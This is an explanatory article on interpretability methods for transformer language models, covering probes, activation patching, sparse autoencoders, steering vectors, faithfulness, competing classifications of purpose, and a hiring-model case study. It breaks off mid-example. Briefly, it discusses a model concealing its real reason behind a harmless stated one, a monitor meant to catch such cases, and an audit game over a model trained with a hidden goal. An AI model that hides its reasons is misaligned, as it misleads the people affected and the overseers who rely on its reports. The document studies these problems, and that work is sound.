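# Interpretability methods for transformer language models, classified by purpose

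## Transformer language models and the tools for looking inside them

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model computes and why it produces its outputs. Engineers build language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by writing a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Language models need interpretability because nobody can tell by reading the numbers why a model got one question right and the next one wrong.

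People interpret language models for different reasons. A doctor may need to decide whether to rely on a suggested diagnosis, and an auditor whether a company should release a model. The purpose of a result is the decision or action it should support, and a method that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for another.

Researchers use the field's terms inconsistently. Some draw fine distinctions between "interpretability" and "explainability", while others, including Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the two words interchangeably. Jacovi and Goldberg also found "accountability", "transparency", "fidelity" and several other words in use for more or less the same property. Usage varies partly because researchers in language processing and computer vision worked on related questions as separate communities, and partly because authors tended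 to define a good explanation by the application they were working on.

"Mechanistic interpretability" also has no settled definition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any work that describes a model's internals. Barez and colleagues reserve it for work that also intervenes on those internals to establish cause and effect. A study that only trains a classifier on a model's internal states is therefore mechanistic under the first definition but not the second. It is simplest to use "interpretability" for every method of finding out what a model computes and why, and "explanation" for an account shown to a person, which makes the term "explainability" unnecessary.

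### One prompt, from tokens to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design that dates from 2017. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For the prompt "The capital city of France is", an example from Rai and colleagues, a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the six words here is one token. The model looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. At this point the vector for "France" contains no information about the rest of the sentence.

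The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to the vector it received:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. Most white-box methods come down to reading activations or changing them.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the activation by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the last position, "is", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every token up to and including "is". It divides these scores by a constant and passes them through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose the score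 after division is 4 for "France" and 1 for each of the other five tokens. The weight on "France" is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + 5e), or about 0.80, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the activation at "is". In effect, it copies information, mostly from "France", to the position where the model will predict the next token.

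The feed-forward block works on each position separately:

FeedForward(h) = W_out · σ(W_in · h)

The first matrix maps the activation to a longer vector, σ is a simple nonlinear function (in the original design it sets negative numbers to zero), and the second matrix maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. Many researchers regard the block as a kind of memory, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also adopts this view. In this view, each neuron has one set of weights that matches a pattern in the activation and another set that the block adds to the activation when the pattern is present.

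Since blocks only add to the activation, the final activation at "is" equals the original embedding plus the output of every block. This running sum is called the residual stream. The model then multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that, because this multiplication distributes over the sum, the logit for "Paris" splits exactly into one contribution per head, one per feed-forward block and one from the embedding. This leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that analysts usually treat as fixed. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the computation repeats. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its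 answer, is generated by the same loop, one token at a time.

The running sum also lets researchers multiply an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped there. This method, called the logit lens, works better on some models than others. Rai and colleagues report that with BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the top token in more than half of the earlier layers is often the input token itself.

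### Black-box and white-box methods

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning, so anyone with access to a chatbot can use them. White-box methods read or change the model's activations or weights, which requires either a model with public weights or the developer's cooperation.

Black-box testing is fast and takes few resources, but behaviour alone does not establish how a model works. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give the same answers to every test question while one follows a general rule and the other a brittle shortcut. They still treat white-box analysis as a complement to behavioural testing because of the computing power and researchers' time it requires.

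Input attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output, and can be black-box or white-box. In the black-box form, an analyst deletes "France", runs the prompt again and records how much the probability of "Paris" falls. The white-box form computes a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a token's embedding changes; integrated gradients is a well-known refinement. Both forms rank the words but don't show what the model did with them. Different methods can also rank the same words quite differently for the same prediction.

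Training-data attribution traces an output to the training examples that influenced it or match it. Some methods search the training text for the same wording. Others, such as influence functions, estimate how the output would change if a given example had carried more or less weight in training.

### Linear probes, and the gap between presence and use

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. One activation h goes in, and the probability that the property holds comes out:

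p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a vector of the same length as h, and b is a single number. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations record that a country is in Europe. She runs a few hundred prompts through the model, each naming a country, and saves the activation at the country's token in one layer. She labels each activation "Europe" or "elsewhere" and fits w and b to predict the labels, leaving the model's weights unchanged. If the probe then does well on countries that were not used to fit it, the property is readable from that layer along the direction w. Repeating this at every layer shows where the property becomes readable.

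A probe can also score well by memorising. The standard check, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on real labels. If a probe gets 95% on real labels and 90% on random labels, its high score mostly reflects its capacity to memorise.

The more serious limitation remains even when the probe passes this check. Probes detect that information is present, and a model can carry information that none of its later layers use, for instance as a leftover from earlier processing. Zhang and colleagues put the point in four words: "Decodability is not causality". To show that the model uses the information, somebody has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. One way is to erase the probe's direction:

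h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The new activation has no component along w. If the model now does worse at a task that should depend on the property, it was using what the probe found. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the model may never have used the information, it may hold a second copy elsewhere, or the erasure may have been incomplete.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run and measures the effect on the output. It needs two prompts, a location in the model and a measure of the output, and it returns a single number. Rai and colleagues pair the prompt about France with "The capital city of Italy is". A suitable measure M is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The subtraction cancels the contribution of any component that raises both logits equally.

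The procedure takes three runs. In the clean run, the analyst feeds in the France prompt and saves every activation. In the corrupt run, she feeds in the Italy prompt. In the third run, she feeds in the Italy prompt again, but overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

effect = M(patched) − M(corrupt)

Suppose M is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupt run and 2 in the patched run. Swapping that one activation recovers 5 of the 7 points between the corrupt and clean runs, or about 71%.

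Some locations give large effects for trivial reasons. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the country's position, so swapping that single vector fully restores the original prediction. After the last layer, swapping the activation at the final position does the same, because the prediction depends only on that position. The interesting results come from the layers between, where the effect moves from one position to the other. In the best-known study of this kind, as described by Zhang and colleagues, Meng and colleagues gave a model a prompt about the Space Needle, for which the right completion is "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" until the model lost the answer, then restored one clean activation at a time. Restoring feed-forward blocks at the subject's tokens in early layers helped recover the answer, as did restoring attention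 at the final token in later layers. This is consistent with the model first retrieving the fact and then moving it to the position where it makes the prediction.

Patching a clean activation into a corrupt run tests whether a component is sufficient to at least partly restore a behaviour, while patching a corrupt activation into a clean run tests whether that component is necessary for it. The results can differ because models often have other ways to produce the same behaviour.

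The choice of replacement also matters. Some researchers set an activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. This can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so a drop in performance may reflect only that unusual state. Rai and colleagues give the example of a component whose activations all lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, where no real activation falls. Using an activation from another realistic prompt avoids this problem.

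The other drawback is the amount of computation, because each location needs its own run and a large model has many locations. A gradient-based approximation scores all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass, with some loss of accuracy.

By patching many components and the connections between them, researchers can identify a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. A standard example is the circuit that continues repeated text. When "Mr Dursley" first appears, one attention head records at "urs" that the previous token was "D". If the text later reads "Mr D", a second head uses that record to raise the probability of "urs". Attribution graphs apply the same idea to units smaller than attention heads and blocks.

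### Sparse autoencoders

Swapping a whole activation is imprecise because one activation encodes many properties at once. Single neurons are a finer unit, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions that share neurons. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed responses can arise even when there are enough neurons to represent each property separately. Whether or not superposition is the cause, researchers now look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that represent a recognisable property.

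A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. An activation h goes in. Out come a long list a of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a reconstruction ĥ of the original activation:

a = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · a + b_dec

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

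loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. A higher λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to inspect, but a less accurate reconstruction of the activation. Zhang and colleagues put the usual number of features at 16 to 128 times the length of the activation, or about 65,000 to 524,000 features for an activation of 4,096 numbers.

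Researchers want to limit how many features are active, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training can't use it. They penalize the sum of the features' strengths instead, because it has a usable slope. However, this penalty also weakens features that really are present. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each activation.

An SAE produces numbered features without names. To label one, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and proposes a description, such as "food". The description may fit those passages but not what the feature does elsewhere. The feature may also play no part in the model's computation, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory. Finally, the features do not cover the difference between h and ĥ, which may contain information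 the analyst needs.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to a model's activations to shift its behaviour:

h̃ = h + αv

The vector v is multiplied by a number α and added to an activation, and the model continues computing from the result. The size of α sets the strength of the shift, and a negative α reverses its direction. The most common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation for one group of prompts from the average for another. For example, researchers can average the activations from prompts that the model refuses, then subtract the average from similar prompts that it answers. Adding this vector during generation should make refusals more likely. The weights do not change, so the effect ends when the addition stops.

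The vector v can be the direction w of a linear probe or the direction of an SAE feature, so steering is a useful test of both. If adding the supposed "food" direction makes the model write about food, the direction has a causal influence on the output, which high probe accuracy alone cannot show. This is still weak evidence about mechanism, because the vector may move several features at once or change the output through a route that the model does not ordinarily use. Researchers usually find a good α by trial and error.

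### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any of these operations can end in an explanation for a person to look at, such as a sentence or a coloured picture. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to that person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the computation that produced the output. Both definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg, and papers from late 2026 still use them.

A model asked how it added 27 and 48 to get 75 might well reply that it added 7 and 8, wrote down the 5 and carried the one. But in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that goes round as it climbs. They propose that the models add by combining the helices of the two numbers, somewhat like turning the hand of a clock. For such a model, the schoolbook explanation would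 be easy to follow and correct as arithmetic, but false as an account of what the model did.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines systems in which one network describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The two networks could develop a code that preserves the activation perfectly but that no human can read.

A user study can show that an explanation is useful without showing that it is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that colours the input words that supposedly drove each answer. In fact, it colours random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People using it do better at their task because the sensible-looking explanations accompany correct answers, even though every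 explanation is false. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use human ratings at all, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the computation would not have needed the explanation.

Tests of faithfulness change the input or the model and check whether the explanation is consistent with the result. If an input attribution marks three words as decisive, deleting them should change the output, and keeping only those three should roughly preserve it. Another test replaces the model's weights with random ones. If the explanation method still produces the same explanation, it cannot have been explaining the model.

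No explanation passes every such test. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find an input where the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees and that researchers should measure it for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed metric for doing so, and argued that language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default because of how developers train the models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), a thesis, still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, since conclusions about the same kind of explanation can change from one task or model to the next.

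## How researchers have classified the purposes of interpretability

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be useless to the person who receives it. A complete circuit diagram of a model that ranks job applicants would probably not help a rejected applicant find out whether her age counted against her. Researchers have therefore tried to list what people want interpretability for. Their lists differ considerably, mainly because some researchers sorted methods, others sorted research questions, and a few sorted the needs of the people asking.

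### General lists of aims

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2016), which predates the transformer, contains the best-known early list of purposes. Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. He named five such concerns: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making.

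Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, but because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

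Trust is harder to define. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, accuracy figures are enough and interpretability adds nothing. Lipton suggested that people may also care about which cases a model gets right. Knowing this is much closer to what a doctor needs when a model suggests a diagnosis.

Arrieta and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, kept Lipton's five aims and added confidence, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. They also matched each goal to the people who have it, such as regulators, managers, domain experts and people affected by a model's decisions. This matching is arguably more useful than the extra goals, because a regulator and a patient can both ask for "trust" but need quite different evidence.

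Both lists mix properties of a model, such as transferability, with properties of an explanation, such as informativeness, and attitudes of a person, such as trust. Both also predate the wide use of chatbots, and neither includes checking a model's statement against its source or changing how a model behaves.

### From techniques to uses

Most surveys of language models start from techniques and add the uses later. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods by training paradigm, separating models that developers fine-tune for one task from models that people direct with prompts. Within each group, it distinguishes local explanations of a single prediction from global explanations of what the model knows in general. It then covers debugging and improving models as uses of these explanations. The split by training paradigm doesn't help much in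 choosing a method, because a linear probe works the same way on both kinds of model.

Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, begin with two functions of explanations. For end users, explanations build trust by making the model's reasoning clear in non-technical terms. For developers and researchers, they reveal unintended biases and places where the model could improve. The paper then divides methods into local analysis (input attribution and the study of individual transformer blocks) and global analysis (probing and mechanistic interpretability). It ends with three uses: editing a model's knowledge, enhancing its capabilities, and controlling what it generates.

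All three are things a developer does to a model. The introduction mentions end users who want to know whether to trust an answer, but the classification leaves them out. The distinction between local and global analysis is also unclear. Luo and Specia classify the logit lens as global analysis, although it reads one activation from one prompt.

In *XAI meets LLMs*, Cambria and colleagues (2024) make a simpler distinction between work that tries to explain language models and work that uses explanations to improve the models' performance. They argue that the field should value the two equally.

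*Locate, Steer, and Improve* is the most thorough attempt to connect techniques to their uses. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier surveys often fail to separate diagnosing a model from intervening on it. They list six ways to locate the components behind a behaviour, including probing, circuit discovery and projection onto the vocabulary (the idea behind the logit lens), and three ways to steer: changing the strength of a component, optimising selected parameters, and adding vectors to activations. The last stage, improvement, covers alignment, capability and efficiency, which they divide into eight scenarios such as fairness, multilingual ability and efficient training. They tag more than 200 papers by the locating and steering methods used.

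This pipeline separates diagnosis from intervention, but it always ends with a change to the model. It therefore doesn't cover an auditor who concludes that a company should not release a model, or a reader who decides not to believe an answer.

Rai and colleagues sort by research task instead, and contrast this with the "technique-centric" surveys by Zhao, Ferrando and their respective colleagues. They recognise three kinds of study:

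- A feature study is either targeted (does this activation encode a given property?) or open-ended (what are all the properties it encodes?).
- A circuit study explains either one behaviour of the model or one of its components.
- A universality study asks whether the same features and circuits turn up in other models or on other tasks.

The distinction between targeted and open-ended studies helps researchers plan a project, because the research question narrows the choice of method. A targeted study can only find properties that somebody thought to look for. The logit lens suits open-ended work, but it mostly reveals what the model is about to output. Rai and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food". The model may well have encoded the fact that the prompt contains French, but the logit lens is unlikely to show it.

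The "tasks" in this scheme are still researchers' tasks. Whether an activation encodes French, for example, is a well-posed question, but the scheme doesn't specify who needs the answer or how they would use it.

### Sorting by the part that carries the effect

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, sort neither by technique nor by task. They sort by mediator, which is the part of a model that carries a causal effect from the input to the output. A mediator can be a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron, or a direction in the activations. They measure its importance by its indirect effect on some measure M of the output:

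indirect effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the mediator's value replaced)

Activation patching can be run in a direction that tests whether a component is necessary. The argument for classifying methods by the part of the model they analyze is that methods with different names often share weaknesses. For example, any two techniques that analyze neurons have the same problem, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features.

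Mueller and colleagues then identify three goals: explaining a behaviour, verifying a hypothesis about a mechanism, and locating a behaviour in order to edit it. For all three, a good mediator uses as little of the model as possible (sparsity), accounts for a wide range of data (generality), affects the behaviour in question and little else (selectivity), and stays true to the original model (faithfulness). Without the sparsity criterion, one could "explain" everything by naming the entire model as the mediator.

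Each goal also has its own requirement. An explanation must be understandable to people, which Mueller and colleagues consider the hardest criterion to measure. A hypothesis must predict how the output changes when someone intervenes on a specific part of the proposed mechanism. An edit must work on the task at hand. Retraining every weight might produce the most successful edit, but it could also have side effects that a sparser change would avoid.

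Their advice on which mediator suits which goal comes down to the following.

| Mediator | Explaining a behaviour | Verifying a hypothesis | Locating and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or block | Too coarse | Too coarse | May be sufficient |
| Single neuron | Poor, because neurons mix concepts | Can be useful | Can be useful |
| Subspace of several learned directions | Less useful | Main use | Less useful |
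| Single learned direction | Good starting point | No specific advice | Early evidence of precise control |

Much of this follows from how hard it is to search for each kind of mediator. A model has few layers, so a researcher can test all of them. In a small model, it is also feasible to test every neuron, but not every set of neurons, since a layer with 4,096 neurons has 2^4096 possible sets. There are infinitely many possible directions, so researchers have to train something, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder, to propose candidates. The trained component can pick up a pattern that the model does not use, which is why faithfulness tends to get worse as the mediators get finer. Subspaces of several directions also require a specific hypothesis and pairs of prompts that isolate the concept. Researchers who are still looking for an explanation usually have neither, while those who have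 both can already test a hypothesis.

This scheme ties goals to standards of evidence more closely than the other schemes for language models do. However, its goals are those of people who study models. "Explaining a behaviour" could mean explaining it to a colleague or to a patient, and an explanation that meets all the criteria for the colleague may not help the patient.

### Six research orientations

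The newest scheme, from Barez and colleagues' survey of methods up to mid-2026, sorts research programmes into orientations. An orientation is a coherent programme with its own goals, assumptions and trade-offs, while a method is a tool that several orientations can share. Barez and colleagues rate each orientation on its expected time to impact, its scalability and its robustness to deception, meaning how well it would work on a model that conceals what it is doing.

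| Orientation | Main aim | Measure of success | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety interventions without complete understanding | Performance on proxy tasks | Medium |
| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the model's computation | Faithfulness, and whether the explanation lets someone simulate the model | High |
| Developmental | Explaining how representations and abilities form during training | Match between signs of abrupt change and the formation of mechanisms | Unknown |
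| Across time | Predicting and controlling future behaviour through training | Accuracy of forecasts and effect of interventions | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Match between self-reports and actual mechanisms | Low |
| Automated | Analysis at a scale that people could not manage by hand | Coverage, scalability, robustness and faithfulness | Low |

A proxy task is a stand-in problem that researchers can test today. For example, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and had teams of auditors try to discover it, as practice for finding a goal that nobody intentionally gave the model.

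The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The "high" for the ambitious orientation describes how well a finished account of a model would withstand deception. No such account exists for a leading model, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

The six orientations are defined by different criteria, so they can overlap. Pragmatic and ambitious researchers disagree about how much understanding is enough. Developmental researchers study training to explain it, while across-time researchers study it to predict and control it. Introspective and automated interpretability are named for who or what does the explaining. A team that used software agents to run probes that need little compute throughout a model's training, as an early warning of bad behaviour, would be doing pragmatic, across-time and automated interpretability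 at once.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the orientations are not mutually exclusive, and suggest that building models to be interpretable from the start may be a separate "Engineering" orientation. This overlap matters little for describing the research community, but it matters more to a reader looking for a method to meet a particular need. They offer that reader some guidance. For instance, they suggest the ambitious orientation for those who want to guarantee that a harmful behaviour is absent, and the introspective one for those who want to give ordinary users accessible explanations.

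### One probe under four schemes

The differences between the schemes are easier to see with a single study. Gurnee and colleagues, whose procedure Rai and colleagues describe, looked for 100 chosen features in seven language models, including whether a passage is in French. They trained a linear probe on activations from a feed-forward block and limited how many neurons it could use. They lowered the limit step by step, each time keeping the neurons with the largest weights. If the probe was usually right when it reported French but missed many French passages, its neurons might be responding to something narrower, such as French nouns.

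| Scheme | Where the probe belongs | Is it mechanistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and Specia | Global analysis | No, probing is a separate branch |
| Rai and colleagues | Targeted feature study | Yes |
| Mueller and colleagues | No category of its own; it is a way to search for mediators | Yes, but correlational |
| Barez and colleagues | Concept-based methods, and also a common tool of pragmatic interpretability | Only if somebody intervenes on what it found |

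Some of these differences are harmless. For example, a probe can be a search procedure and also serve a targeted feature study. But even within one survey, Barez and colleagues list probes as an example of concept-based methods in one place and treat probing as its own family in another.

The last column reflects disagreement over what "mechanistic" means. If a company's safety policy required "mechanistic evidence" that a model had some property, it would be unclear whether the French probe qualified. The policy would have to specify what counts as evidence, such as a test showing that erasing the probe's direction changes the model's output.

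None of the four placements identifies the French probe's purpose, either. The closest is "pragmatic", but it describes the attitude of researchers who like to use probes and doesn't specify what a particular probe should help someone decide.

### Redundant, incomplete or inconsistent

These problems predate the surveys of large language models. In the workshop paper *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) examined ten taxonomies and found that each was redundant, incomplete or inconsistent, and that some had more than one of these flaws.

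A taxonomy is redundant when two of its dimensions make the same distinction. One of the ten taxonomies separated methods built into a model from methods applied afterwards, then repeated that distinction in a dimension for "in-model" and "post-model" explanations. A taxonomy is incomplete when some methods fit none of its classes. Another of the ten had classes for methods that use gradients, perturb the input or simplify the model, but none for methods that examine attention weights.

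The most common fault in these classifications is inconsistency, which usually comes from mixing answers to different questions. One taxonomy listed "examples", "attribution", "rules" and "hidden semantics" as types of explanation. Examples and rules are forms an explanation can take. Hidden semantics, meaning what the model's internal units represent, is the thing being explained, and a researcher could explain it by giving examples.

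Søgaard also objects to a distinction that most of the ten share, between intrinsic methods, which produce explanations as part of the model's own operation, and post-hoc methods, which come afterwards. "Afterwards" can mean after the model has made a prediction, for methods that explain a single prediction, or after training, for methods such as probes. A probe trained alongside the model during the last pass through the training data does not clearly belong to either category.

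The taxonomies also contradict one another. Søgaard found only six methods that appear in more than one taxonomy, and four of them are classified inconsistently. One of the four is LIME, an input attribution method that perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the results. Most of the taxonomies classify it as local, but one classifies it as both local and global. Six methods is a small sample, and whether a taxonomy is flawed depends partly on the reader's judgement, but the examples are specific enough to check, and most of them are correct.

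Søgaard's replacement classifies methods along two dimensions. A method is global if it fits parameters to a sample of data, and local otherwise. It is forward if it uses the model's ordinary forward pass, and backward if it sends gradients or relevance scores back through the model. Under these definitions, the linear probe is unambiguously global and forward.

These categories are precise, but they are only loosely connected to people's needs. Søgaard observes that people often use local methods to justify individual decisions, such as why a bank rated a customer as high-risk, and global methods to describe a model's biases or test its robustness. But people can also use a local method to study a model's general behaviour, by running it on thousands of cases and summarising the results.

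### Does sorting by purpose do any better?

Classifying methods by purpose would fail Søgaard's test because one method can belong to several categories. A linear probe, for example, can help detect bias, monitor a deployed model or answer a scientific question.

A classification by purpose should sort uses of methods rather than the methods themselves, because one method can serve several purposes. A use consists of a method, the question it is used to answer and the decision that depends on the answer. Meng and colleagues, for example, applied causal tracing to a prompt about the Space Needle to study where a model stores a fact. Their editing method, ROME, runs the same procedure to choose which weights to change. The scientific use needs evidence that the account of where the fact is stored is true of the model, whereas editing needs evidence that the edit changes the intended fact and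 leaves others alone. An edit might do that even if the account were wrong.

This deals with methods that serve several purposes, but uses can also overlap. Removing a bias is one way to correct a model, and discovering a bias could stop a release. The simplest remedy is to apply the tests for each purpose in a fixed order and assign the use to the first purpose that matches. The order is a convention, and a different order would change how some borderline cases are classified.

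Checking a statement and deciding whether to rely on a model are separate purposes, although one often leads to the other and a critic could also call them redundant. A journalist can trace a quotation to its source without forming any view of the model that supplied it. A doctor who receives a predicted risk of heart failure has no source to look up and must decide whether the model tends to be right in cases like this one.

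It is fair to object that the six purposes below are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues include efficiency among their uses, but making a model run more efficiently without changing its behaviour does not fit comfortably under any of the six. Neither does protecting the privacy of people in the training data, which Arrieta and colleagues list. Barez and colleagues mention learning from a model, for instance by extracting chess ideas that its developers did not have. This can count as scientific understanding, although the knowledge is about chess rather than the model. People will keep finding new decisions that interpretability could inform, so a list can cover the main purposes but is unlikely ever to be complete.

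### Six purposes and how to tell them apart

To classify a use, put the questions in this table to it from the top and stop at the first "yes".

| Purpose | Test |
|---|---|
| Detecting and removing bias | Is the question whether the model treats groups of people differently, or how to make it stop? |
| Auditing and monitoring for safety | Could the answer block a release, or lead somebody to halt or investigate a running model? |
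| Correcting and steering behaviour | Will somebody change the model's weights or activations because of the answer? |
| Verifying information | Will somebody check a particular statement against evidence, or trace where it came from? |
| Deciding when to rely on a model | Will a person accept or reject an output because of the answer? |
| Scientific understanding | Is the answer worth having even if nobody does any of these things? |

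The French probe could belong in several rows. A developer who uses it to check whether French speakers get worse medical advice is looking for bias. One who adds the probe's direction to the activations so that the model replies in French is steering. A linguist who wants to know at which layer a model first represents the language of a text is doing science, and doesn't need the direction to work for steering.

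## How a purpose determines which method is suitable

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The model reads a CV, answers "invite" or "reject", and adds a sentence giving its reason. It rejects a woman who applied to be a warehouse supervisor, and five parties ask why: the applicant, the recruiter who must approve the rejection, an outside fairness auditor, the developer who maintains the system, and a safety team.

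They will use the answer differently. The applicant will contest the rejection or work on her CV. The recruiter will confirm the decision or overrule it. The auditor will report whether the system treats men and women differently, and the developer will change the system if it rejects people for bad reasons. The safety team worries that the model states a harmless reason while acting on another, and may suspend it.

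*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who need explanations into similar groups: subjects, operators, validators and developers. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, usually know their own field well but not the technology. Developers usually know the technology but not the field, and subjects often know little about either. The safety team fits this scheme least well, since it has a validator's aims and a developer's knowledge. One person can also hold several roles, so it is safer to choose a method based on the decision to be made than on the person's job title.

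### From the decision to the method

The decision a person has to make determines what kind of claim they need to support. "The model's activations contain the applicant's gender" is a claim that information is present, and a linear probe can support it. "The model rejected her because of her gender" is a claim that the model used the information, so testing it requires changing that information and checking whether the output changes. "The model never conceals its reasons" is a claim of absence, and its strength depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for counterexamples.

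The applicant and the recruiter need an explanation of one output, while the auditor needs to know about all outputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) expect this difference to affect what kind of explanation people need. A few cases are rarely enough to answer a question about all outputs. If changing the name on a CV alters 1% of decisions, an auditor who tests 100 pairs of CVs has a 37% chance of seeing no change (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 pairs, the chance is below 1%.

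Limited access rules out many methods. The applicant can't run the model, so somebody has to run the tests for her. An outside auditor may be able to submit CVs but not see activations, which rules out probes and patching. If the company rents the model from another firm, its own developer may not be able to see activations either.

Limits on time and money rule out more methods. A recruiter might have a minute per application, whereas someone investigating discrimination can spend hours on an explanation. The applicant's question isn't among the purposes for which Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most needed, which are finding intentions that can't be seen in the outputs, understanding how a behaviour arises, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs.

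Finally, the choice of method depends on which error would be worse. Suppose the model conceals its real reason in 20 of 100,000 decisions, and a monitor catches 19 of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. About 1,000 of its 1,019 alarms are false. A safety team can accept this if people review the alarms, because missing a case is worse than spending time on a false alarm. But a single alarm would be very weak evidence that the model had concealed its reason for rejecting a particular applicant.

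These considerations lead to a different method for each person.

| Who asks | Suitable method | Worse error |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Counterfactual: the smallest change to her CV that turns "reject" into "invite" | A false reason, which sends her after a qualification that won't help |
| Recruiter | Checking the stated reason against the CV, together with the model's record on similar cases | Confirming a wrong rejection |
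| Fairness auditor | Many pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of gender | Missing a bias |
| Developer | Input attribution to find suspicious words, then activation patching to find where they take effect | A fix that misses the cause or damages other decisions |
| Safety team | Behavioural tests, plus a probe that picks out cases to investigate | Missing a concealed reason |

The first three methods are all black-box. This fits with a 2024 review of interpretability research. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* found that non-developers are less interested in internal components than developers of language technology are. Dhar and colleagues also recommend counterfactuals for subjects, operators and validators, but they recommend sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing only for developers. These recommendations are design advice based on the methods' properties and each group's needs, rather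 than experimental results.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the changed CV. But the applicant can't always act on it. If the smallest change that gets her invited is a man's first name, she can do little except complain, and the auditor should know about it.

Some of these questions hardly need interpretability. For example, an ordinary accuracy figure measures the model's record on similar cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are unnecessary where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where people have studied a problem well enough to trust the system without one, as with sorting post by postal code.

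### Present but unused: an invented example

People most often go wrong in moving from "present" to "used", so this example works through that step with invented figures.

The developer trains a linear probe to predict applicants' gender from a middle-layer activation at the last token of the CV. The probe is right on 98% of CVs it wasn't trained on. The same kind of probe gets 51% on random labels, so memorising doesn't explain the first probe's accuracy.

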